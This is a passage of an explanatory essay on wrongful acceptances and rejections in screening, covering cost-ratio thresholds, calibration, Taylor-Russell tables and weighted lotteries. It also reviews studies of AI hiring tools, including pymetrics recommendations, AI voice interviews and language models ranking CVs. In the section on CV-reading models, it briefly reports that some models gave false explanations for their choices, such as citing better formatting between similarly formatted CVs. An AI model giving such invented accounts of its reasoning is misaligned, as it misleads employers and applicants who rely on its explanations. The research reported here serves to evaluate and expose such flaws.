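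Consider an employer deciding whom to interview. Let C_A be the cost of a wrongful acceptance, which at this stage means an interview with someone unsuitable, and let C_R be the cost of a wrongful rejection. If an applicant has a probability p of being suitable, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_A for an interview and p × C_R for a rejection. The interview is at least as good a choice as the rejection when

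p ≥ C_A / (C_A + C_R)

If a wasted interview costs £200 and missing a good candidate costs £2,000, the employer should interview anyone whose chance of being good is above 200/2,200, or about 9%. At that threshold, on average one in eleven candidates is good, and the ten wasted interviews cost as much as missing that one. The employer should therefore interview many people who are probably unsuitable. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule and gives an opposite example, in which a bank sensibly refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

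Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both doesn't change the threshold. The costs need not be in money, but they must be measured from the same starting point, which Elkan warns is easy to get wrong. For example, an employer might count a good candidate as a £2,000 gain if interviewed and a £2,000 loss if rejected. This counts the same £2,000 twice and lowers the threshold to 4.8%. Elkan advises measuring every gain and loss from the position before the decision. The £2,000 should also be the gain left after subtracting the £200 cost of interviewing the good candidate.

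The rule gives a threshold of 0.5 only if the two errors cost the same. In the example, that threshold would mean rejecting an applicant with a 30% chance of being suitable, at an expected cost of £600, to avoid an interview with an expected cost of £140. Yet 0.5 is a common default, as Millard, Sperrin and colleagues point out in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025). Standard learning algorithms aim for the highest accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, which counts every error equally. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, a large machine learning conference and one on fairness and accountability. Flores and colleagues note that using accuracy in criminal sentencing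 would mean counting a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release.

### What the scores have to mean

The rule needs a probability, and a screener's score may not be one. Scores are calibrated if about 20% of the people who score 0.2 are suitable, and likewise for every other score. A screener can rank applicants correctly without being calibrated. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each piece of evidence as independent. It tends to rank cases well but pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1. An applicant with a real chance of 15% might score 0.02, and a threshold of 0.09 would then reject someone the employer should interview. To correct for this, the employer can find the score at which 9% of people turn out to be suitable and set the threshold there.

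The mix of cases in the training data also affects the scores. Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, but only one in ten real applicants is suitable. Elkan shows how to correct for this if suitable people look the same in the training data as among applicants, and unsuitable people do too. A score of 0.5 means even odds in the training data, but the odds are nine times lower among applicants, so the real chance of being suitable is 10%. The default threshold is therefore almost right for an employer that wants 9%. One can tell little from a threshold about how an organisation weighs errors without knowing what the scores measure. The pymetrics threshold of 0.5, for instance, applied to scores for how closely applicants resembled current staff.

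Checking calibration requires outcomes, and an employer that has always used a threshold of 0.5 has none for applicants who scored between 0.09 and 0.5. It could collect outcomes by accepting a few of these applicants at random before lowering the threshold.

### When the number of places is fixed

The rule also assumes that the employer can interview everyone above the threshold. If 300 applicants have at least a 9% chance but there is time for only 40 interviews, the employer should see the top 40, and the threshold becomes the fortieth person's score. The cost ratio then no longer affects who gets an interview, but the employer can still use it to decide whether to make time for more. If the next person in line has a 35% chance, interviewing them is worth £570 more than rejecting them (0.35 × £2,000 − 0.65 × £200).

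With limited places, the two errors also stop trading off against each other. If the organisation fills every place, then

misses = suitable applicants − places + wrongful acceptances

In the earlier case of 300 suitable people and 50 places, 10 wrongful acceptances meant 260 wrongful rejections. A screener that ranked people better and made only 4 wrongful acceptances would wrongly reject 254. Moving the threshold cannot achieve this reduction, because the number of places determines the threshold. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) considers the stricter case in which "suitable" means being one of the best 50 applicants. Each wrongful acceptance then displaces one of the best 50, so the two errors are equal in number and sensitivity equals the success rate among those accepted.

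### How much a selection test is worth

How much a better ranking helps depends on the applicants and the number of places as well as on the test. In 1939 the psychologists Taylor and Russell published tables that give the share of accepted applicants who succeed, based on three numbers. The validity of a test is the correlation between people's scores and their later performance. The selection ratio is the share of applicants accepted, and the base rate is the share of applicants who would succeed if accepted. The tables assume that scores and performance follow a joint bell-shaped distribution.

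*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for these calculations, works through an example of a test with a validity of 0.35, a base rate of 50% and a selection ratio of 20%. The third row of the table shows this example per 1,000 applicants, and the other rows use the same formula for other cases.

| Validity | Base rate | Places | Accepted people who succeed | Success rate among accepted | Sensitivity |
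|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.19 | 50% | 200 | 121 | 61% | 24% |
| 0.35 | 50% | 200 | 139 | 70% | 28% |
| 0.42 | 50% | 200 | 147 | 74% | 29% |
| 0.35 | 50% | 50 | 39 | 78% | 8% |
| 0.35 | 50% | 500 | 307 | 61% | 61% |
| 0.35 | 10% | 200 | 40 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.35 | 90% | 200 | 194 | 97% | 22% |

The third row nearly matches the organisation in the earlier sections, where 140 of 200 accepted people succeeded. If half of its applicants were suitable, a test of ordinary validity would produce that result and miss about 360 suitable people. Most of those misses would be unavoidable, because with 200 places even a perfect test would turn away 300 of the 500 suitable people.

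The same test appears much better with 50 places than with 500, because 78% of those accepted succeed instead of 61%. But its sensitivity, the share of suitable applicants it accepts, is only 8% with 50 places, compared with 61% with 500. A high base rate can also make a test look good. When 90% of applicants are suitable, 97% of those accepted succeed, but 90% would succeed if places were assigned by lottery. The test adds only 14 successes over a lottery, compared with 39 when half of the applicants are suitable.

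Validities of 0.19 and 0.42 are realistic. They are the average validities of unstructured and structured interviews reported in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and is scored the same way. Earlier estimates were 0.38 and 0.51. Sackett and colleagues argue that researchers had overcorrected for range restriction by taking large corrections from studies of applicants and applying them to studies of existing staff, where the problem is usually small. Validity also varies a lot between settings, and for structured interviews it is probably below 0.18 in about one setting in ten.

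When Sackett and colleagues wrote, there was no comparable body of evidence for newer tools such as scored games and automated video interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends that developers report how much an AI tool adds to a strong existing procedure. In the table, a screener with a validity of 0.35 yields 39 more successes than a lottery but 8 fewer than a structured interview, though few employers could interview all 1,000 applicants.

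Schonemann and Heene (2009), in *Predictive validities*, likewise argue that a correlation is an incomplete measure of a test's usefulness, because the base rate and the number of places matter too. They conclude that the Graduate Record Examination, a test for applicants to graduate school, often produces more wrong decisions than random admission would. Under Taylor and Russell's assumptions, a test with any validity always produces fewer errors than a lottery for the same places. But it can produce more errors than tossing a coin for each applicant, because a different number of people would be admitted. If 900 of 1,000 applicants are suitable and there are only 100 places, 800 suitable people will be rejected even with a perfect test, because there are too few places, whereas tossing coins would produce about 500 errors.

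### Cheap checks and entitlements

When a person checks the applications that software lets through, a wrongful acceptance by the software costs only the time spent on the check. If a recruiter spends £10 worth of time on each application and recognises 60% of the suitable people, forwarding a suitable applicant is worth roughly 60% of £2,000, or £1,200. The software's threshold for letting an application through should then be below a 1% chance that the applicant is suitable. Hospitals looking for trial patients can use software this way, to screen patients before staff read the notes.

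Each stage also rejects some suitable people. If half of all applicants are suitable, a single test with a validity of 0.40 that passes half of all applicants will pass 63% of the suitable ones. The same software guide adds a second test, with a validity of 0.35, that also passes half. Of the applicants who pass both tests, 71% are suitable, up from 63% with one test, but the share of suitable applicants who get through drops to 42%. A low threshold at the first stage helps only if somebody reads the extra applications with an open mind, and the ICO's findings suggest that some recruiters simply follow the software's ranking.

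*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome's distinction between claims and rights. Two patients who need the same kidney each have a claim to it, and the strength of one claim depends on the other. A right involves no such comparison, so when eligibility gives someone a right to a benefit, neither a quota nor a high cost ratio can justify an agency's refusal to provide it.

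If eligibility can be checked, the agency can ask for more evidence before accepting or rejecting a claim, and it can reasonably consider how much to spend on doing so. Suppose a benefit is worth £6,000, either error costs that much, and a phone call and a search of payroll records would settle the matter for £50. Under the threshold rule, the agency would refuse a claimant with a 40% chance of being eligible, at an expected cost of £2,400, far more than the cost of the check. Refusing without a check would save money only if the chance of eligibility were below 1%, and even then an eligible person who was refused would have a right to the benefit.

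### Whose costs count

The costs so far have mostly been the organisation's own. An employer with many good applicants may lose very little by missing one, because the next is nearly as good. If the loss is only £300, the threshold rises to 200/500, or 40%. But if the rejected person takes months to find an equally good job and loses £3,000 in wages, counting both losses lowers the threshold to 200/3,500, or about 6%. An employer that considers only its own costs will reject all applicants between 6% and 40%. An agency that faces penalties for overpayments but not for wrongful refusals has an even stronger incentive to reject people, since its own C_R is close to zero and its threshold close to 100%.

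This argument is weaker when there is a single vacancy. If an extra interview changes who gets the job, the new person's £3,000 gain is roughly matched by someone else's loss. Society is better off only to the extent that the new person does the job better or needs it more. Private decision-makers reject too many people mainly where accepting someone creates a benefit that the organisation does not receive.

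One such benefit is information about how good a worker is. An employer that takes on a beginner finds this out, and if the result is public, other employers can use it. The first employer bears the cost of the trial, while the worker gets most of the gain. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, argues that firms will therefore hire too few inexperienced workers if those workers have no way to compensate them. Pallais tested part of this in an online marketplace by hiring 952 workers at random and giving them public evaluations, some detailed and some coarse. These workers did substantially better in later employment, and more detailed evaluations helped further. Because they were chosen at random, the improvement must have come from the job and the evaluation, not from a difference in ability. The result also suggests that employers had been passing over people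 they were willing to hire once they knew more about them.

An institution that counts only its own losses can also set its acceptance threshold too low. If a medical school admits someone who becomes a dangerous doctor, patients suffer more than the school does. A student who leaves without a degree may have debts that do not appear in the university's accounts.

The harm to a rejected person also depends on what other organisations do. One rejection matters little to an applicant with nine other good prospects. But if all ten employers use the same screener and it underrates that applicant, the tenth rejection may force them to leave the profession. No employer has a reason to include this harm in its own C_R.

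### Lotteries among near-equal applicants

Some philosophers see the main problem as the repetition of an error rather than the error itself. On this view, an employer that uses a silly criterion does not wrong the people it rejects, because it has no duty to them to pursue its own interests efficiently. But when a whole sector uses the same criterion, some people lose access to an important part of life, and that needs a justification. Jain and colleagues cite a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use hiring software from the same vendor, HireVue, though a shared vendor may build a different model for each client.

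They propose making some decisions by lottery. Suppose five employers can each accept a quarter of the same applicants. If all five use the same ranking, they choose the same people, and 75% of applicants get no offers. If each holds an independent lottery, the share rejected by all five is 0.75 to the fifth power, or 24%. The total number of offers is the same, but more people get at least one and fewer get several. This helps in hiring, because someone with several full-time offers can generally accept only one.

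Jain and colleagues also offer a reason that applies to a single employer. Several models can be equally accurate overall but reject different people, and a slight change in the training data may change who is rejected. An employer that chooses one model and treats its ranking as final assumes more certainty than the evidence supports. Broome argues from fairness that if two people with equal claims should have equal chances, someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance. He therefore recommends a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims have better chances. Some schools and medical schools have used lotteries for admission, and hospitals have used them to allocate scarce COVID-19 treatments.

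An obvious objection to weighted lotteries is that they can pass over the stronger candidate. Jain and colleagues discuss a version from the philosopher Brad Hooker, which they illustrate with two patients who need the same organ, one with a 99% chance of survival and the other with a 1% chance. A weighted lottery would occasionally give the organ to the second patient, which seems very unfair to the first. They propose a partial lottery instead. With 250 places for 1,000 people, the top 125 get in directly, and the next 250 enter a draw for the other 125 places. The remaining 625 have no chance, as under a strict ranking. This meets Hooker's objection but creates two cutoffs instead of one, and people just below the lower cutoff may still feel unfairly treated.

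Most employers would object that a partial lottery is less efficient. In a simulation where one in four people was accepted, it reduced the expected share of successful choices by about 2%. It cut systemic rejection by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers. Jain and colleagues also used records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland, where the aim was to select the quarter most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year so that they could get help. None of these people had received that help, so their outcomes were available whether or not a model would have selected them.

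The researchers trained the same type of model eleven times on different random halves of the training data. People selected by all eleven versions got a place, and those selected by only some entered a draw, weighted by how many versions had selected them. With random forests, 32% of the places went into the draw. Of the people given places, 64.1% did stay unemployed, compared with 64.3% without a lottery, a loss of one correct choice in every 500 places. With decision trees, selections varied far more between versions, so 74% of places went into the draw and the share fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. In the simulation, lotteries also reduced accuracy more when places were scarcer, which matters for employers that interview one applicant in twenty. But an organisation that holds a draw gets outcomes for people near its threshold, which it can use to check its scores.

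Accountability is harder to preserve with a lottery. A rejected applicant who asks for a reason may learn only that they lost a draw, and a dishonest employer could blame chance for a decision it made out of favouritism. Publishing the odds in advance and recording the draw so that an auditor can repeat it would largely solve the problem of favouritism. An applicant rejected for scoring 0.49 against a threshold of 0.50 also gets no good explanation, only one that sounds more precise, and a lottery at least makes the lack of a good reason explicit. A lottery does not correct a biased score, so if the screener underrates some group, few of its members will reach the draw.

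Lotteries are also unsuitable for some decisions. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a court must judge each defendant on the facts and not by comparison with other defendants. The same reasoning applies to entitlements, where a lottery would deny some people what they have a right to.

### Reporting results over a range of cost ratios

An organisation that refuses to choose a ratio still implies one when it sets a threshold for acceptance. If scores are calibrated and places are unlimited, a threshold t implies that a wrongful rejection is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a wrongful acceptance. A threshold of 0.1 makes it nine times as bad, and a threshold of 0.8 only a quarter as bad. Nobody can prove that missing a good candidate costs £2,000 and not £500 or £20,000, but stating the ratio lets other people disagree with it.

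An organisation can also report results for several ratios instead of relying on one. Suppose a study with randomised acceptance has found that 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. With a strict threshold, the screener accepts 40 suitable and 20 unsuitable people. With a lenient one, it accepts 85 suitable and 215 unsuitable people. The table shows the total cost of errors, counting each wrongful acceptance as 1.

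| Cost of a wrongful rejection | Reject everyone | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold | Accept everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 230 | 900 |
| 5 | 500 | 320 | 290 | 900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 620 | 365 | 900 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 3,020 | 965 | 900 |

The lenient threshold is best for any ratio between about 4.3 and 46. An employer who believes the ratio is 5 and an applicants' group that puts it at 40 can therefore agree to use it. Below 4.3 the strict threshold is better, and above 46 it is best to stop using the screener and accept everyone.

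Medical researchers plot the same kind of comparison as a decision curve, which shows a model's net benefit at each threshold alongside the results of treating everybody and treating nobody. Millard and colleagues caution that net benefits at different thresholds cannot in general be compared or added up, because the unit changes with the ratio. Options in the table can therefore be compared within a row but not between rows. For a single summary figure, Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over ratios that somebody might seriously defend. The Brier score, a common measure, averages over every possible ratio, including ones that no doctor would consider reasonable.

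The same approach works when the number of misses is uncertain. The organisation that accepted 200 of 1,000 applicants had 60 failures, and it missed 40 suitable people in one of the earlier cases and 240 in the other. If it could have accepted more people, 40 misses outweigh the failures when a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a failure, and 240 misses do so when a miss is more than a quarter as bad. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a failure, the misses outweigh the failures in both cases, by 400 to 60 or by 2,400 to 60.

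## What do studies of AI hiring tools in use show?

Much of the belief that hiring software rejects good applicants goes back to *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues for Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. Its evidence for this claim was employers' opinion that their own filters were rejecting viable candidates. That opinion deserves some weight, because employers have little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own hiring. But they were guessing, because they don't see how the people they reject would have done.

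Researchers have since obtained much better data on who gets rejected. They have analysed millions of recommendations from one vendor, run experiments with real applicants, and tested language models on CVs whose relative merits were known. Most of this work doesn't measure whether a rejection was wrong, though some of it allows a partial answer.

### Four years of pymetrics recommendations

The largest study, by Bommasani and colleagues, covers recommendations that pymetrics made between December 2018 and December 2022. It includes 4.2 million applications from about 3.4 million people to 156 employers in 11 industries. Pymetrics supplied the data and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto their findings.

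Each pymetrics model scored applicants on how closely their play in online games resembled that of a client's current employees. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples. If it chose mediocre ones, the model would give higher scores to applicants who played like them.

Bommasani and colleagues first compared racial groups. US guidance treats a group as suffering adverse impact if its impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the company's applications and found no adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they pooled the applications in their data. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

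They then tested each position separately, and some of them failed.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
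| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Pooling data across jobs can hide a gap of this kind. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White people apply for each type of job. The tool recommends 70% of Black and 60% of White applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 40% and 60% for the finance jobs. The pooled rates are 55% and 60%, a ratio of 0.92, but the ratio in finance is only 0.67. US guidance is to compare rates for each job separately, because a high recommendation rate for warehouse jobs doesn't help someone rejected for a finance job. The official example for New York City's audit law, by contrast, appears to pool data from several employers.

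The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions, out of 1,746, that had enough data on Black applicants. Only 40% of applicants stated their race. The 10.6% figure includes a correction for the number of tests, because a few fair positions among several hundred will fail by chance. Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. Outside researchers had confirmed that it did so for seven models, in a study that pymetrics funded. The applicants for a particular job may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics had checked the model. If so, a vendor's test before release cannot replace a check on the actual applicants.

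In the positions with adverse impact, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward if the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-selected group. These figures don't measure wrongful rejections, because the number of suitable people the software rejected could be larger or smaller. Even with equal selection rates, the software could reject many suitable people from every group.

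Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good any applicant was, and they did not test whether the games predict performance at work. They also counted "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is reasonable when a position has thousands of applicants. But they did not know what hiring managers did with the recommendations, and some clients saw the scores as three colours or five bands instead of a yes or no. The study therefore measures unequal rejection by one vendor's software but cannot give a miss rate.

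### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues compared how often pymetrics turned down all of a person's applications, known as systemic rejection, with how often this would happen if the decisions were independent. For example, if three positions each have a 50% rejection rate, independent decisions would give someone who applied to all three a 12.5% chance (½ × ½ × ½) of being rejected every time. The researchers calculated this chance for each person, using the actual rejection rates of the positions they had applied to, and averaged the results. If systemic rejection is more common than this baseline, the decisions agree with one another more than they would by chance.

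The share of applicants who got no recommendation was higher than independent decisions would have produced, regardless of how many positions they applied for. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. About half of applications passed, so independent decisions would have produced about 6%. Of the 522 people who applied for ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) got no recommendation. Independent decisions would have produced about 0.1%, or less than one person.

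For comparison, the researchers used data from an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and personal details as coming from one person. Of the 318 invented people with four applications, 28.9% heard back from no company, compared with a baseline of 33.3%. Of the 124 with ten applications, 3.2% heard back from none, compared with a baseline of 6.4%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences from the baseline were small enough to be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra systemic rejection in the pymetrics data may therefore be a feature of centralised screening.

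The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, and competent recruiters working separately would often reject the same weak ones. Suppose that half of all applicants could do any of the jobs, the other half could do none of them, and every employer judged perfectly. Every employer would then reject the same half, however often they applied. This rate of systemic rejection would be far above the baseline even though no employer had made a mistake. Systemic rejection can therefore occur when employers make the same correct judgments as well as when they make the same errors, and the pymetrics data cannot distinguish the two. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants across employers that use unrelated screeners.

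There are nevertheless specific reasons to expect shared errors at pymetrics. Forty-two of the models were each used by more than one company, so a person who applied to two companies with the same model could get the identical score twice. Even where the models differed, 12 of the 16 games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. If someone played the games badly because of a fever, every client's model would use those results for the next eleven months, whereas separate tests would limit the effect to one application.

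Pymetrics could also calculate what would have happened if people had applied more widely, which no researcher could do with human recruiters. It ran a random sample of applicants through 495 models and got results for 939 people. Each of them got a recommendation from at least 52 models (11%). So people who were rejected everywhere they applied had, by the software's standards, applied for the wrong positions.

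Nobody applies for every job, so the study also simulated people who applied only for positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. They would have needed 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The 25 applications would secure only one recommendation, and a recruiter who read that application might still reject it.

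*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* disputes that shared software leaves more people without work. If employers use the same ranking and the first hires the top candidate, the next can hire the runner-up. If every employer uses a different ranking, someone could come second everywhere and never get a job. The pymetrics threshold was fixed, so rejected applicants did not move up as others found work. But applicants who were recommended weren't necessarily hired, and the number of jobs presumably didn't depend on the software.

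The same paper gives more weight to the objection that sharing one algorithm loses the benefits of using several, which can compensate for one another's errors and try out more kinds of candidate. If a shared screener underrates a good applicant, no second screener can correct the mistake, and someone less suitable gets the job. The paper also notes that sharing makes bias easier to find, because the bias is in a single algorithm rather than spread across many. In the pymetrics study, for example, one vendor's records were enough to reveal a pattern at 156 employers.

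Employers that buy different products may still judge applicants similarly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms hiring from the same applicants for the same job description. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and 75% if all the firms had used one model. Some agreement is desirable when every firm wants the same kind of person, and the simulation does not show how much of the agreement was justified.

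### When an AI conducts the interview

Two field experiments randomly assigned real applicants to different kinds of interview. Both show how automation can change who gets through, though neither tested software that rejects people by itself.

The larger study, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), covered about 70,000 people applying for real jobs. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). A human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each applicant, and human recruiters then evaluated the interview and decided whom to hire. A third group could choose their interviewer, and 80% of them chose the AI, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

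Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there after 30 days. The people hired were no less productive. Most recruiters at the company had predicted that the AI would do no better than humans. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to more consistent interviews, which covered more of the information that matters for the decision. The transcripts support this explanation, though the experiment did not vary consistency separately.

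The result can also be used to estimate how often human interviewers wrongly reject applicants. If the company made 100 offers after human interviews, it would have made 112 to an equally large group interviewed by AI. Applicants were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been equally good. At least 12 people in the human group therefore missed an offer they would have received after an AI interview. If "suitable" means good enough for an offer after an AI interview, human interviewing had a sensitivity of at most 100/112, or 89%. The retention and productivity figures make it unlikely that the extra offers simply went to weaker candidates.

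This calculation assumes that the two groups were not competing for a fixed number of jobs. If they were, each extra offer in the AI group may have taken an offer from someone in the human group, and the gap would overstate the errors. The calculation also can't provide a miss rate for the AI interviews, because nobody knows how many good applicants would have been rejected whichever kind of interview they had.

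The experiment provides no evidence about earlier stages of hiring either. *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the trial's registration, states that the applicants randomised had already passed an initial screening, so anyone whom that screening wrongly rejected is missing from both groups. Technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

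### Applicants who leave before anyone decides

The other experiment found that employers who use an automated interview can lose good applicants before anyone has assessed them. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised real jobs in the United States for programmers, web designers and content creators, and received 3,296 applications. The researchers told applicants they had passed the first stage and randomly assigned them to one of three next steps. One group only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested. A second had to book a live video interview with a person. The third and largest had to record answers to set questions on a commercial platform.

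The table shows how many completed the step they were given. The last three rows cover applicants who looked especially well qualified.

| Applicants | Confirmed interest by clicking a link | Live interview | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| Postgraduate degree | 88% | 77% | 41% |
| Top 25% by relevant experience | 88% | 77% | 39% |
| Top 10% by CV score | 92% | 71% | 44% |

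Recorded interviews cut the share of applicants who continued by more than half. The best qualified left at about the same rate as everyone else, so the extra step didn't mainly discourage weak or half-hearted applicants. Men and women were equally likely to click the link, but women were 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview.

The employer cannot make up for these losses by assessing the recordings well. Of every 100 applicants in the top tenth by CV score, 56 never recorded an interview. Even if the assessor recognised every good candidate among the other 44, the whole process would have a sensitivity of at most 44% for this group. The employer would see no error in its records, because the missing people appear to have withdrawn by choice.

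Clicking a link takes seconds, so part of the 45-point drop comes from having to do any interview at all. Live interviews are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is 28 points. But the live group had only 94 people, so its completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 77%. The evidence is weaker still for the top tenth by CV score, where the difference between live and recorded interviews could easily be due to chance.

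The researchers told some applicants that software would assess their recording and others that people would. This made a statistically insignificant difference of 3 percentage points. Video deterred slightly more applicants than audio, by 6 points. Most of the loss of applicants therefore came from the one-way format rather than the prospect of an AI assessor.

A follow-up survey of 606 people with relevant skills suggests why. Those who imagined being invited to a recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live interview. They also rated the process as less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 instead of 7.8. Both beliefs were associated with a lower stated willingness to take part. Applicants seem to conclude that an invitation to a recorded interview means little because the interview costs the employer so little.

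The popularity of the AI interviewer in the Philippines shows that automation doesn't always put people off. The AI interviewer there held a conversation, whereas the American applicants had to talk to a recording. But the countries and occupations also differed, and the applicants in the Philippines were choosing between two interviews, so they had already decided to have one.

Avery and colleagues also tested how well the platform's software scored the people who finished. The software scored transcripts of 1,019 interviews, and four professional recruiters scored the same interviews. A shortlist based on the software's scores would have included over 10 percentage points more women than one based on the recruiters' scores, and over 7 points more people from under-represented racial minorities. A year later, the researchers looked up applicants on LinkedIn. The software's scores were generally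 at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job, left unemployment or reached a senior role.

This design avoids part of the selective labels problem. The researchers could look up low scorers as well as high scorers, because the outcomes came from the wider labour market, not one employer's staff records. But finding a job elsewhere is a less direct measure of success than doing the job well. Over 60% of the Fortune 100 used this platform, so other employers may have assessed the same people with the same software. If they did, its scores would predict who got hired even if they were poor measures of ability. The scores also cover only people who completed the interview.

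### Language models that read CVs

Early research on language models as screeners mostly tested for bias. Researchers gave a model the same CV under different names and checked whether its decision changed. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used this method and found racial and gender disparities in how language models matched CVs to jobs.

Newer models did not significantly favour White names in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of profiles identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes 2.1 percentage points more often for White names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points.

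Comparing individual pairs reveals more errors than comparing averages. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, gave the two profiles different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these differences cancelled out, so the gap between the groups was only 3 points. But one of the decisions in each of those pairs must have been wrong, as with the identical CVs that Privacy International submitted. The most consistent of the newer models gave different answers in only 2% of pairs. The true share of pairs with an error could be higher, because these percentages don't include pairs in which a model wrongly rejected both profiles.

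In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise the better candidate, which a name test doesn't measure. For each of 186 job advertisements, they had language models write a CV that met exactly the stated requirements. They then produced better versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and worse versions by removing one to three required ones. The screening models compared two CVs at a time and had to choose the better one, or abstain if they found no difference. Because the researchers had created the differences themselves, they knew which CV was better without needing to measure anyone's performance in the job.

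The table shows how often five of the nine models chose correctly. Each range covers CVs written by two different language models.

| Model | CVs differ by one qualification | By two | By three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

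When the typical model made an error, it abstained 93% of the time and chose the worse CV 7% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, chose the worse CV in 65% of its errors. Abstaining does no harm if a person then reads both applications. But the better candidate can still lose if the employer's system responds to "no preference" by advancing neither candidate or by picking one at random.

The models did less well on real CVs, which the researchers took from an online forum and edited in the same way. The share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 dropped from 94% to 87% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 97% to 92%. Today's leading models would probably score higher, because all of the tested models are now at least a generation old and the larger and newer ones did best. However, an employer may well be using a cheaper or older model.

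These percentages don't measure how many suitable people a screener would miss. A screener that picks the better of two CVs 90% of the time could miss few suitable people or many, depending on the number of places and how close the applicants are. Castleman and colleagues think that applicants for competitive jobs often differ by only one qualification, and the models were least accurate when the difference was that small. In the test, the better candidate is also simply the one with more of the listed qualifications. The test can therefore detect rejections that were wrong by the stated criteria, but not the rejection of someone who lacked a qualification and would have excelled.

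When given two equally qualified candidates whose CVs indicated different races or genders, most models chose one of them in more than 10% of cases instead of abstaining. Some models produced false explanations for their choice, such as better formatting when the two CVs were formatted similarly. When the researchers forced a choice, the models tended to select White men least often, though GPT-5 selected all groups at almost the same rate.

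How an employer sets up the model also affects its judgments. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 CVs for 14 kinds of job and asked for judgments in six forms. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than a pass or fail. When the models compared two CVs, the order of the CVs significantly affected which one they chose. Names, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes, made little or no difference. An employer that asks for a yes or no may therefore lose information that the same model could have provided, and an applicant can lose a comparison because of the order in which the CVs were presented.

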